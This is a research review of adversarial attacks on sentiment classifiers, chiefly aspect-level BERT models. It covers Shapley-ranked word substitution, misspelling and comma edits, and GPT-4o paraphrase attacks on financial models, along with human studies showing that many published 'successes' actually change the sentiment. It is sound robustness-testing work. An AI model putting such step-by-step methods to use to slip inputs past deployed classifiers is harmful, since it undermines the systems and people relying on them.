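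BERT's suggestions usually fit the grammar, but a word with the opposite meaning often fits just as well. When Mamta and Ekbal ran BERT-Attack and BAE on "it is very easy to integrate bluetooth devices", both attacks changed "easy" to "hard". The classifier then predicted "negative", which is correct for the new sentence, but both attacks counted the changed prediction as a success.

Testers rarely need to program the search loop themselves. TextAttack, a Python toolkit by Morris and colleagues (2020), divides an attack into a goal, a set of constraints, a way of transforming the text and a search method, and a tester can replace each part separately. For an aspect-level classifier, one of the constraints has to prevent changes to the aspect words.

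### What general attacks do to the aspect

Mamta and Ekbal show why that constraint matters with the laptop review "Thanks for great service and shipping!" and the target aspect "service". An existing attack changed the review to "Thanks for continued concern and shipping!" The new sentence no longer mentions the service, so a reader could not judge the sentiment toward it, and the condition that the target must keep its label, H(S′, a) = y, cannot hold. A model that changes its answer from positive to neutral is arguably correct.

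Multi-word aspects are even easier to damage, because replacing one word is enough. "Quick and has built in virus control" became "quick and has flaws in virus control", which breaks up the aspect "built in virus control" and adds a complaint. In another sentence, BERT-Attack changed the aspect "compact computing" to "convex computing", and BAE changed it to "hard computing".

Leave-one-out ranking probably makes a general attack more likely to edit the aspect words. An aspect-level classifier has to match the aspect it is given to the same words in the sentence, so deleting those words can change its output considerably. They then rank near the top, and the attack edits them early. This should happen more often with classifiers that are better at locating the aspect.

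Mamta and Ekbal measured how often attacks alter the aspect in SemEval laptop reviews. BERT-Attack altered it in 20.42% of sentences, BAE in 25.53%, and TextBugger, a 2018 attack that changes both characters and whole words, in 29.32%. Success rates for these attacks on aspect-level classifiers therefore include many sentences that are no longer fair tests.

### An attack that keeps the aspect

Mamta and Ekbal's attack follows the common loop with two changes. It ranks words by Shapley values, which account for combinations of words, and it never replaces a word of the target aspect. Like TextFooler, it has black-box access and receives the model's probabilities.

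Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the n words of the sentence and the payout is the model's prediction. The value of word j is

φ_j = Σ_Q [ |Q|! (n − |Q| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(Q ∪ {j}) − v(Q) ]

The sum runs over every set Q of the other words, including the empty set, and |Q| is the number of words in Q. The function v(Q) is the model's expected output when it is given only the words in Q, minus its expected output when it is given none.

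The formula is easier to understand if you imagine revealing the words one at a time in random order. A word's contribution is the change in the model's probability for the label when that word is revealed, and its Shapley value is the average contribution over all possible orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the words in Q come before word j.

Leave-one-out ranking can miss important words when two words have the same effect and either one is enough. In "they don't just look good; they deliver excellent performance", suppose, with invented numbers, that either "good" or "excellent" raises the probability of "positive" by 40 points and that the second word adds nothing. Deleting either word alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out ranking scores both at zero. With Shapley values, whichever of the two is added first contributes 40 points and the other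 contributes none, so each averages 20 and the attack can identify both as important.

Calculating Shapley values takes more queries than deleting words one at a time. A 13-word sentence has 8,192 combinations of visible and hidden words, but only 13 single deletions. SHAP, the software Mamta and Ekbal use, normally estimates the values from a selection of these combinations. They do not report how many queries their attack makes, so its efficiency is hard to compare with TextFooler's.

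Each partly hidden sentence is submitted to the model with the aspect attached, so the scores apply only to that sentence and aspect. The same sentence can therefore have a different ranking for each of its aspects.

The attack then goes through the words in order of influence, skipping stop words. If a word belongs to the context, meaning anything outside the target aspect, the attack masks it, takes BERT's top 50 predictions for the gap and keeps those with the same part of speech. If the word belongs to the aspect, the attack leaves it in place and uses BERT to generate a word to insert beside the aspect. If the aspect has several words, the new word goes outside the whole phrase to keep it intact.

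In both cases, the new sentence must have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original, according to a sentence encoder. If any remaining candidates make the model predict the wrong label, the attack picks the one among them most similar to the original and stops. If none do, it keeps the candidate that gives the correct label the lowest probability and moves to the next word.

Only the target aspect has this protection. Other aspects in the sentence count as context, so the attack may replace their names or the opinions about them. The definition of an adversarial example allows this, but such a rewrite does not strictly preserve the sentence's meaning.

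### The attack on one sentence

Mamta and Ekbal use the sentence "boot time is super fast, around anywhere from 35 seconds to 1 minute" to explain the two groups of words. The aspect words are "boot" and "time", and the other eleven are context. The candidates and numbers in the rest of this example are invented.

Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95, and the most influential words are "fast" (0.30), "super" (0.12) and "time" (0.07). The attack starts by hiding "fast". BERT's replacements include "slow", "quick" and "short", all adjectives. "Slow" would change the prediction, but the sentence containing it has a similarity of only 0.77 to the original, so the filter removes it. "Quick" and "short" both pass the filter, but neither changes the prediction. The attack keeps "short" because it lowers the probability of "positive" more than "quick" does.

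| Step | Word considered | Edit | Probability of "positive" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | none | 0.95 | positive |
| 1 | fast | replace with "short" | 0.78 | positive |
| 2 | super | replace with "very" | 0.64 | positive |
| 3 | time | insert "initial" before "boot time" | 0.38 | neutral |

The result is "initial boot time is very short, around anywhere from 35 seconds to 1 minute". A reader would still call it positive about the boot time, so the new prediction is an error. The outcome also depends on the similarity filter. If the version with "slow" had scored 0.81, the attack would have accepted it in the first step and recorded a success, even though the edit had changed the sentiment.

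In practice, successful edits can be much smaller. In one of Mamta and Ekbal's outputs, a reviewer calls the Mac mini "probably the simplest example of compact computing out there". Inserting "any" before "compact computing" changed the prediction from positive to negative. In another, "i was given a demonstration of windows 8" is neutral about Windows 8, and inserting "the" before the name changed the prediction to positive.

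### Results on laptop reviews

Mamta and Ekbal fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT on the SemEval laptop reviews, giving it the sentence and aspect as a pair. The model got 76.82% of the test items right before any attack. The table compares their attack, labelled "Shapley attack", with the three general attacks, which they adapted to the same paired input. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the original and rewritten sentences.

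| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity | Sentences with altered aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 26.67% | 65.57% | 15.4% | 0.89 | 20.42% |
| BAE | 22.06% | 70.68% | 14.51% | 0.83 | 25.53% |
| TextBugger | 22.22% | 70.46% | 16.8% | 0.85 | 29.32% |
| Shapley attack | 11.02% | 87.09% | 13% | 0.92 | 0% |

After the Shapley attack, the model classified only about 70 of the 638 items correctly. The attack changed fewer words than the others, and it preserved every target aspect (the zero in the last column) because it cannot edit aspect words. The similarity of 0.92 also partly reflects the attack's design, since it rejects every sentence that scores 0.8 or less on the same kind of measure. An intact aspect and high similarity don't guarantee that the sentiment is unchanged, and human readers gave the original label to only 80% of a sample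 of the rewrites.

To measure the effect of the ranking, Mamta and Ekbal replaced it with two simpler ones.

| Word ranking | Accuracy after attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 33.90% | 21% |
| Leave-one-out | 26.67% | 14.9% |
| Shapley values | 11.02% | 13% |

Changing words in a random order still lowers accuracy to 33.90%, a much larger drop than random selection caused in the TextFooler experiment. Jin and colleagues fixed the share of words changed in that experiment, whereas this attack could keep changing words until it succeeded. In such a search, part of the effect of a poor ranking is that the attack makes more edits.

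The leave-one-out result needs some caution, because 26.67% is also exactly the accuracy after BERT-Attack in the main comparison. If the row repeats that result, the difference of nearly 16 points reflects more than the ranking, since BERT-Attack also lacks the insertions beside the aspect. In another of Mamta and Ekbal's experiments, replacing only context words left an accuracy of 26.23%, almost the same as BERT-Attack. Insertions alone left 51.47%, and both together brought accuracy down to 11.02%. Much of the advantage over BERT-Attack may therefore come from adding words around the aspect, although the replacement-only version is not fully equivalent to BERT-Attack, which can also replace the aspect words themselves.

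The filters have a large effect too. Raising the minimum similarity makes the rewrites closer to the originals and the attack weaker.

| Minimum similarity | Accuracy after attack | Success rate | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11.02% | 87.09% | 0.920 |
| 0.85 | 20.47% | 77.32% | 0.936 |
| 0.90 | 26.98% | 69.02% | 0.954 |
| 0.95 | 38.25% | 56.35% | 0.973 |

The same model's measured accuracy can be 11% or 38%, depending on one setting. When that setting is 0.90, the Shapley attack lowers accuracy about as much as BERT-Attack does, but its edited sentences are more similar to the originals.

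Smaller choices can also change the result. When Mamta and Ekbal removed the part-of-speech filter, accuracy after the attack barely changed, from 11.02% to 10.63%. But when they kept the filter and replaced the Stanford part-of-speech tagger with one from NLTK, another language toolkit, accuracy rose to 17.6%. A tester comparing two models therefore has to use the same software and settings for both, and anyone reporting a result has to name them.

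### The same attack in Hindi

The procedure needs a masked language model, a sentence encoder and a part-of-speech tagger, which exist for many languages. It does not need an antonym dictionary like the one used to build ARTS. Mamta and Ekbal therefore repeated the experiment on Hindi reviews from twelve domains, using a version of BERT pretrained on 104 languages. They describe it as the first attack on an aspect-level classifier for a language with few such resources.

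Before the attacks, the model got 74.71% of the Hindi items right. The Shapley attack reduced accuracy to 20.40% by changing 15% of the words, with an average similarity of 0.89. A Hindi version of BERT-Attack reduced accuracy to 32.53%, changed 17% of the words and altered the aspect in 27.38% of sentences. Another attack, apparently the Hindi version of BAE, reduced accuracy to 28.00%.

The effect of the ranking is clearer in the Hindi results, because the leave-one-out figure does not match that of any other attack. Accuracy was 48.00% with a random order, 29.81% with leave-one-out and 20.40% with Shapley values, so ranking by Shapley values lowered accuracy about nine points more than leave-one-out did. The Hindi model also held up better than the English one under the full attack, but this is weak evidence about the models themselves because the reviews, the labels and BERT's suggestions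 all differ between the two experiments.

### Misspellings, digits and commas

An attack can also keep the same words but change how they are written. Hofer, Schöttle and colleagues (2021) used three such edits in what Mamta and Ekbal describe as the first attack on an aspect-level BERT classifier. The edits introduce common misspellings, insert a misplaced comma, or use leetspeak, an internet style that replaces letters with similar-looking digits ("excellent" becomes "3xc3113nt"). The attack selects the words to edit with leave-one-out ranking.

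Mamta and Ekbal programmed all three and ran them on their laptop classifier, which started at 76.82%.

| Edit | Accuracy after attack | Success rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leetspeak | 57% | 25% | 0.70 |
| Misspelling | 59% | 22.5% | 0.61 |
| Comma | 69% | 10% | 0.97 |

These attacks are much weaker than those that replace words. They are also easier to defend against, since a spelling checker can undo many of the edits before the text reaches the classifier. Leetspeak can even make a word unreadable to people. Mamta and Ekbal list "3xc3113nt performance" with a human label of neutral, which suggests the opinion was no longer legible.

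The comma attack is the most informative of the three, despite its low success rate, because it leaves every word in place and can hardly change the reviewer's opinion of a laptop. In one example, the classifier changed its prediction for heat output from positive to negative when "the nicest part" became "the nicest , part". The loss of nearly eight points from commas is almost certainly due to a real lack of robustness, whereas some of the loss under BERT-Attack or the Shapley attack comes from edits that changed the sentence's sentiment.

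The comma attack also works in Hindi, where it reduced accuracy from 74.71% to 70.4%. The other two attacks depend on English spelling and on the resemblance between Latin letters and digits.

### Choosing words by their closeness to the aspect

Vázquez-Hernández, Algredo-Badillo and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Oriented Adversarial Attacks for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Models*, object that ranking words by their effect on the prediction takes many queries, which a real attacker may not be able to make. They instead choose the words without querying the model. Their program averages the aspect's word vectors and calculates the cosine similarity between that average and the vector of each other word in the review. It replaces each word whose similarity reaches a threshold (0.4 worked best) with its closest synonym, without searching for the synonym that would most affect the prediction.

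The tests covered three levels of access to the model under attack. In the white-box test, the model was a small convolutional network that used lists of positive, negative and neutral words. The attacker had those lists and changed a word only if it was on one of them. In the gray-box test, the same type of network classified restaurant reviews, and the attacker knew the data but not how the model performed on them. In the black-box test, the attacker produced rewrites with a local model, saved those that changed its prediction, and ran them on a different classifier based on BERT.

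| Access | Model | Reviews | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Convolutional network | Laptops | 95.91% | 30.61% | 7.79% |
| Gray-box | Convolutional network | Restaurants | 80.21% | 69.34% | 19.96% |
| Black-box | BERT-based | Laptops | 80.77% | 15.05% | 14.52% |

The abstract gives only the first result, a reduction of 65.30 points with 7.79% of the words changed. That result is for the network with the known word lists, tested on only 49 laptop reviews. The number classified correctly fell from 47 to 15, a difference of 32 reviews. The starting accuracy is far above the 78.53% that BERT-PT reached on the usual 638 laptop items, which suggests that these reviews are easier or that the labelling differs. On 889 restaurant reviews, the same method reduced accuracy by less than 11 points while changing more than twice the share of words.

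The black-box result, a fall to 15.05% on transferred rewrites, is more relevant to current classifiers, but it is surprisingly strong. Rewrites that fool one model often fail on another. When Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler's successful rewrites of long movie reviews on other models, those models still classified between 74.9% and 90.2% of them correctly. The large fall could mean that task-specific edits transfer unusually well, as Vázquez-Hernández and colleagues conclude, or that many of the rewrites are hard to understand.

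Some of the published examples support the second explanation. One reviewer wrote that the service from Toshiba "went above and beyond the call of duty". The attack changed this to "last above and beyond the phone of responsibility", with a reported similarity of 98.6%, because "phone" is a synonym for "call" in a different sense. Other edits are harmless, such as replacing "data" with "information" in "excellent speed for processing data", so a changed prediction there is clearly an error. But that attack edited a word related to the topic of speed and left the opinion word "excellent" alone, so closeness between word vectors does not reliably identify the words that express the opinion.

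Vázquez-Hernández and colleagues claim that their black-box attack outperforms Mamta and Ekbal's Shapley attack in success, words changed and similarity. Their own figures show an advantage only in similarity (98.7% against 92%). The two attacks reduce accuracy by almost the same amount, 65.70 and 65.80 points, and the Shapley attack changes slightly fewer words. The attacks were also tested on different classifiers, and the two papers cite different editions of the SemEval data. The comparison gives no reason to prefer either attack, except that the newer one needs far fewer queries.

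### Paraphrases from a large language model

All these attacks change a sentence in a few places but keep its structure. A large language model can rewrite the whole sentence, which gives the search many more options and usually produces fluent English. Research on financial news shows how this works, although its classifiers assign one sentiment to a whole text.

An early study, *Sentiment Spin* (2023), used GPT-3 to rewrite sentences from Financial PhraseBank, a collection of financial statements with human sentiment labels. It targeted methods that count positive and negative words from a dictionary, which are easy to fool because a writer only has to avoid the listed words. The rewrites succeeded on close to 99% of negative sentences.

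In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Can Turetken (2024) used GPT-4o to attack two stronger models: FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text, and FinGPT, a larger language model adapted to finance. According to the working paper's abstract, the attack changed the predictions for a substantial share of sentences in three public datasets. The study later appeared in the *Journal of Banking and Finance*, and the detailed figures here come from tommijohnsen's review of that version, *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*.

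According to the review, GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of each sentence x. The attack ranks every paraphrase x′ by a ratio:

similarity of x and x′ according to GPT-4o / similarity of x and x′ according to the target model

A high ratio means GPT-4o represents the two sentences as nearly the same while the target model represents them as different. The attack tries at most the three best candidates, after GPT-4o checks that each has the same sentiment as the original. The attack needs no human labels, as Can Türetken (2024) points out in an earlier thesis on the method, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization*.

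On Financial PhraseBank, FinBERT's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0% and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5%. The review notes that FinBERT had been fine-tuned on the same dataset, so its original score partly reflects how well it fits familiar sentences. The attack changed 30% of FinBERT's predictions on Financial PhraseBank, and 54% and 50% on two datasets that were new to it. It changed 22% of FinGPT's predictions on Financial PhraseBank and a little over 40% on the other two.

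The review calls this a black-box attack, while the working paper's abstract calls it white-box. The attack uses no gradients, but calculating the ratio requires the target model's internal representation of each sentence, which a customer who sees only labels or probabilities would not have. The method needs more access than TextFooler.

Many of the errors came from single words. FinBERT correctly classified a sentence as positive when it said a company had "narrowed its net loss", but classified the paraphrase as negative when it said the loss "fell". It made a similar mistake when a neutral forecast said sales would "fall between" two amounts. Both models also had trouble with sentences that gave two figures without a word such as "rose" or "up" to show the direction.

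*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) offers a mathematical account of why such paraphrases exist. One model, the proxy, decides whether two sentences are close in meaning, and another model is the target. For a small change δ to a sentence's representation, the quantity of interest is a ratio of the form

R(δ) = (δᵀ A δ) / (δᵀ B δ)

where A measures how far the change moves the sentence for the target and B how far it moves it for the proxy. The largest value of R shows how much the target's view can shift while the proxy still considers the meaning the same. Whether the prediction changes depends on that shift and on how close the sentence already was to the boundary between two labels. The paper tests this with FinBERT as the target and Sentence-BERT, a sentence encoder, as the proxy. The same reasoning applies to any attack with a similarity filter,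 because the filter is only as good as the model that calculates the similarity.

A paraphrase attack depends on selecting the paraphrases that do the most harm. *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax* (2026) had small language models paraphrase 5,000 Yelp reviews and used the results without selecting among them. For RoBERTa and one of the paraphrasing models, 573 predictions changed, 291 from wrong to right and 282 from right to wrong. Accuracy rose slightly, perhaps because the paraphrases were shorter and more typical of the reviews RoBERTa was trained on. An attacker would keep only the 282 paraphrases that caused errors. Testers should therefore count all the paraphrases when measuring how ordinary rephrasing affects a classifier, and search among them when looking for its weaknesses.

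A fluent paraphrase can still change the sentiment. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) found that many paraphrased news texts had large shifts in sentiment despite scoring high on an automatic similarity measure. GPT-4o's own sentiment check may catch some of these cases, but the same model writes and checks the paraphrase, so it can make the same error at both stages. For an aspect-level classifier, the tester also has to check that the paraphrase still names the target. A language model may well turn "great service" into "the staff were helpful", which is still praise but no longer mentions the service by name.

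## Checking that the label and the meaning survived

A classifier that changes its answer after a rewrite is wrong only if a careful reader would keep the original answer. The automatic filters in attacks measure similarity and fluency, and a sentence can score well on both even when its opinion has reversed. Several research groups have asked people to judge the output of well-known attacks and found far fewer fair rewrites than the success rates suggest.

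### What the automatic filters measure

Most word-level filters compare word vectors, which are often similar for words with opposite meanings. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) point out that GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, gives similar vectors to "cheap" and "pricey". Counter-fitted vectors, which TextFooler uses, reduce this problem by using a dictionary to push antonyms apart. When Xu and colleagues switched their own attack to counter-fitted vectors, the share of outputs that kept the original sentiment rose from 46% to 64%. Most of the rest had no clear sentiment.

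Sentence-level filters compare vectors of the whole text. Such a vector reflects the topic, the structure and every word, so changing one adjective may barely change the vector, even if that adjective carries the whole opinion. The encoder also doesn't receive the aspect as input, so the filter can't distinguish a changed opinion about the target from a changed opinion about something else in the sentence.

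*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that passed both of TextFooler's similarity filters. A critic wrote that a film's makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "deliver a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack, although most readers would probably also call the new sentence negative.

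A threshold's effect depends on which texts the program compares, as well as on the threshold's value. TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, so every step can pass while the text drifts far from the original. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) made the program compare each version with the original, without changing the thresholds. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on Yelp reviews fell from 90.47% to 49.22%.

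A part-of-speech filter protects the grammar and does nothing for the sentiment, since "easy" and "hard" are both adjectives. Fluency filters have the same limit. They usually rely on the probability P(s) that a language model gives a sentence s, adjusted for its length |s|, because every extra word lowers the probability. One such score is

A(s) = log P(s) / ((5 + |s|) / 6)^0.8

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (*Elephant in the Room*, 2020) used the difference in this score between the original and the rewrite. They had first tried a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences, but it rated some strings of jumbled words as very acceptable. Even a perfect measure of fluency would not rule out "Terrible burgers, and crispy fries" as a rewrite of "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", although the sentiment towards the burgers is reversed.

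A filter can also look for the label directly. Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, train a masked language model to predict missing words in texts of each class. For a new phrase b in a text x with label y, they calculate

R = L(x, b, y) / max L(x, b, y′)

where L is the likelihood of the phrase under the model for a given class, and the maximum covers every label y′ other than y. They reject the phrase if R is below 1, meaning that it fits some other class better. In "boot time is super ___", the word "slow" should be likelier in negative reviews than in positive ones, so a positive review could not receive it.

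This filter is closer to what a tester needs, but it uses the class of the whole text. Applied unchanged to aspects, it would tend to reject "soggy fries" in a review that is positive about the burgers, even though the sentence is a fair test for burgers. A version for aspects would need training on sentences paired with a target and that target's label.

### What people said about the rewrites

Xu and colleagues ran one of the few studies that had people judge sentiment separately from meaning. They tested six attacks on three sentiment classifiers of older types: two LSTMs, which read a text word by word, and one convolutional network. Automatic measures showed that three of the attacks mostly produced incoherent text. Crowdworkers judged the output of the other three, TextFooler, HotFlip and TYC. HotFlip and TYC use the model's gradients to choose words.

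For each attack, the workers judged 50 rewrites of short Yelp reviews, half originally positive and half negative. They saw only the rewrite when they labelled its sentiment, and could answer "cannot tell". They also labelled 50 unmodified reviews. The table shows their answers when each attack was strong enough to lower the classifier's accuracy to about 70%.

| Text | Original sentiment | Opposite sentiment | Cannot tell |
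|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified reviews | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| TextFooler | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| HotFlip | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| TYC | 33% | 33% | 34% |

In the first row, people disagreed with the official label of 14% of reviews that nobody had altered, so a realistic ceiling is 86% rather than 100%, and TextFooler's 69% is 17 points below it. With 50 texts per row, each of these figures could be off by around ten points or more. Still, TextFooler's rewrites had the opposite sentiment more than three times as often as the originals, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment.

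Morris and colleagues had judges rate whether a rewrite's changes preserved the meaning of the original, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They object to the usual question, whether two texts are "similar", because people tend to say yes when only a few words differ. TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and those of GeneticAttack, another synonym attack, averaged 2.70. Both are below 4 ("agree"), the minimum they propose. A grammar checker also found more errors in the rewrite than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's outputs.

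They then looked for similarity thresholds that match human judgement and arrived at 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. The version of TextFooler they started from required only 0.5 for words. They added the grammar checker as a third filter and attacked BERT again.

| Reviews | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
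| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (single sentences) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Removing the word threshold raised the success rate on Rotten Tomatoes the most, from 10.6% to 52.9%. The rate was 28.7% without the sentence threshold and 11.6% without the grammar checker. A tester who can use only one strict filter should therefore apply it to individual words.

Hauser and colleagues asked workers to rate single-word substitutions from 1 to 7 on whether they preserved the meaning. For each of four attacks, workers saw 100 pairs of short text fragments with the changed word highlighted. The table includes PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from WordNet.

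| Attack | Minimum sentence similarity | Success rate on Yelp | Average rating | Substitutions rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.878 | 90.47% | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | none | 92.23% | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 0.2 | 93.47% | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 0.936 | 31.50% | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE has the strictest sentence filter but the worst ratings. It doesn't compare BERT's suggestions with the words they replace. BERT-Attack has the same weakness, and its replacements on Yelp tend to be words associated with the wrong label. Of the original words, 75% were relatively most frequent in reviews with the correct label, compared with only 36% of their replacements.

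To get from single words to whole rewrites, Hauser and colleagues assumed that a rewrite is valid only if every substitution in it is valid, and that the substitutions are independent:

P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words, and q is the share of valid substitutions. TextFooler's q is 0.24, so a rewrite that changes two words has a 5.8% chance of being valid, and one that changes three has a 1.4% chance. Over all successful attacks, they estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's rewrites and about 1% of BAE's are valid. Their headline figure, that 96% to 99% of attacks do not preserve meaning, comes from these estimates.

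That figure is an estimate from ratings of individual words, because nobody rated the complete rewrites. It also measures whether the meaning survived, which is a stricter test than whether the label did. Replacing "pizza" with "pasta" in a glowing review changes what the customer ate but not the sentiment. In the study by Xu and colleagues, readers judged that 69% of TextFooler's rewrites kept their sentiment, which would be impossible if every change of meaning also changed the label. The two studies used different models and reviews, but not different enough to explain the gap between 4% and 69%. For aspect-level tests, the share of wrong labels is the more useful number, provided that the target is still in the sentence.

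### AdvGLUE

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built human checking into a public benchmark, *Adversarial GLUE* (AdvGLUE). It covers five tasks from GLUE, a collection of tests of English language understanding. The relevant one is SST-2, which has no aspects and asks a model to label a sentence from a film review as positive or negative.

The benchmark uses 14 methods for changing text. Five change words: TextFooler, BERT-Attack, TextBugger (used here for typing errors), SememePSO (which takes substitutes from a database of word meanings) and CompAttack (which combines these approaches). Three restructure sentences, for example by paraphrasing them to fit a grammatical template. Two add distractions, such as a random web address. The last four come from sets of examples that people wrote or generated from expert templates. For SST-2, the examples come from CheckList templates that test negation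 and the order of events.

For the word attacks and the restructured sentences, Wang and colleagues followed these steps:

1. Attack three models trained on the ordinary data: a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.
2. Keep only the examples that fool all three.
3. Discard word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed, and keep the restructured sentences most similar to their originals.
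4. Train crowdworkers on 20 ordinary examples, and accept those who get at least 85% right.
5. Have five of these workers label each remaining example.
6. Keep the example if at least four agree and their label is the original one.

For SST-2, the attacks succeeded on an average of 63.48% of the sentences that the models had classified correctly. After filtering, 6.47% remained. TextFooler fell from 95.38% to 8.97%. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between judges, rose from 0.26 to 0.52. It is calculated as

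κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the observed share of pairs of judgements that agree and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. By the usual convention, 0.4 to 0.6 is moderate.

The abstract of *Adversarial GLUE* reports that around 90% of the generated examples either change the meaning or mislead human annotators. The details in the paper support a weaker claim. The automatic filters in steps 2 and 3 removed about 60% to 80% of the examples before any person saw them, because they failed to fool the other models or changed too many words. An example that fools only one model can still be fair. Of the examples that reached the workers, about 30% to 40% failed for lack of agreement and another 20% to 30% because the workers agreed on a different label. People therefore rejected roughly 50% to 70% of the examples they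 judged, which is still a very high share for rewrites that had already passed the automatic filters.

The finished SST-2 test set has 1,420 items. The table shows the accuracy of the models tested in 2021. The last four rows show results for BERT and RoBERTa trained with methods intended to make them more robust.

| Model | Accuracy on AdvGLUE SST-2 |
|---|---|
| BERT (large) | 33.03% |
| ELECTRA (large) | 58.59% |
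| RoBERTa (large) | 58.52% |
| T5 (large) | 60.56% |
| ALBERT (XXLarge) | 66.83% |
| DeBERTa (large) | 57.89% |
| BERT with SMART | 25.21% |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 50.92% |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 61.69% |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 47.61% |

With two labels, guessing would give about 50%, so BERT did worse than chance. This happened because most of the items were chosen for having fooled another BERT and two RoBERTa systems trained on the same data. The scores measure how models do on sentences selected to be difficult, and are weak evidence of how often a random fair rewrite would cause an error.

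The human comparison also needs care, because the workers' 87% on the filtered SST-2 attacks was scored against the majority vote of the same workers. Step 6 requires four votes out of five, so a randomly chosen worker can be expected to agree with the majority at least 80% of the time. The human filtering also skipped the distractions and the template sentences, 478 of the 1,420 items, because their labels were considered valid by design or already checked.

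### Errors that remain after filtering

Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than the research on attacks suggests. The published success rates do overstate its weakness, but the filtered tests still find errors. In one example from the strict version of TextFooler by Morris and colleagues, a critic advised readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. BERT correctly classified this as negative, but switched to positive when the attack changed "film" to "films", which doesn't alter the critic's opinion.

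Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model*, reach a similar result with a different filter. They trained a classifier to tell attacked sentences from ordinary ones, and let the attacks keep only rewrites that it classified as ordinary. On SST-2, BERT-Attack's success rate against BERT fell from 87.2% to 11.5% and TextFooler's from 61.0% to 31.4%. Some of the remaining successes are probably invalid, because the filter tests only whether a sentence looks natural and a fluent reversal of the opinion can pass. When trained on TextFooler's output for SST-2, the filter also wrongly flagged 18.9% of the untouched sentences.

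The results for short film reviews agree more closely than the papers' titles suggest. Morris and colleagues found valid-looking errors for 10.6% of Rotten Tomatoes sentences, and TextFooler's rate on SST-2 was 8.97% after AdvGLUE's filtering. The criteria differ, but both results suggest that a synonym attack can find a fair rewrite that BERT gets wrong for roughly one sentence in ten. Accuracies on AdvGLUE are low because the benchmark collects such sentences.

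### Correcting the success rate of an aspect attack

The main human evidence for aspect-level classifiers is a small check by Mamta and Ekbal. They took 100 outputs of their Shapley attack and 100 of BERT-Attack, all from English laptop reviews. Three linguists labelled the sentiment and rated grammar and preservation of meaning from 1 to 5.

| Attack | Original label kept | Grammar | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
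| BERT-Attack | 71% | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Shapley attack | 80% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The Shapley attack keeps the aspect intact and scores high on similarity, but the linguists did not give the original label to one in five of its outputs. Its nine-point advantage over BERT-Attack is within the margin of error, which is about twelve points with 100 sentences per attack.

The attack's published success rate is 87.09%. If 80% of the successes are valid, the corrected rate is 0.8709 × 0.80, or about 70%. The classifier's published accuracy falls from 76.82% to 11.02% under the attack, a loss of 65.8 points. If only 80% of that loss is real, the accuracy after the attack is about 24%. For BERT-Attack, the same calculation gives a success rate of 47% and an accuracy of about 41%.

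These figures assume, among other things, that all 100 outputs were successful attacks, which Mamta and Ekbal do not specify. If the 100 included failed attacks in the usual proportion, the invalid rewrites could all be among the successes, because changing the opinion in a text is an easy way to change the classifier's answer. The rate would then be 87% minus 20 points, or 67%.

The calculation also treats every disagreement with the original label as the attack's fault. Mamta and Ekbal's linguists did not label any unmodified reviews as a control, so their ordinary rate of disagreement is unknown. Let s be the published success rate, v the share of rewrites that receive the original label, and h the share of originals that do. A rough correction is

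corrected success rate = s × v / h

For illustration, the table uses h = 86%, the figure for crowdworkers in *Elephant in the Room*. Linguists may well do better, and labelling laptop reviews with a neutral option is a different task.

| Assumption | Shapley attack | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Every success is valid (published rate) | 87% | 66% |
| Successes are valid if people give the original label | 70% | 47% |
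| The same, but people also mislabel 14% of originals | 81% | 54% |
| Failed attacks were in the sample, and every invalid output was a success | 67% | 37% |

Sampling error adds about eight points either way to the 80%, which moves the Shapley attack's 70% to anywhere between 63% and 77%.

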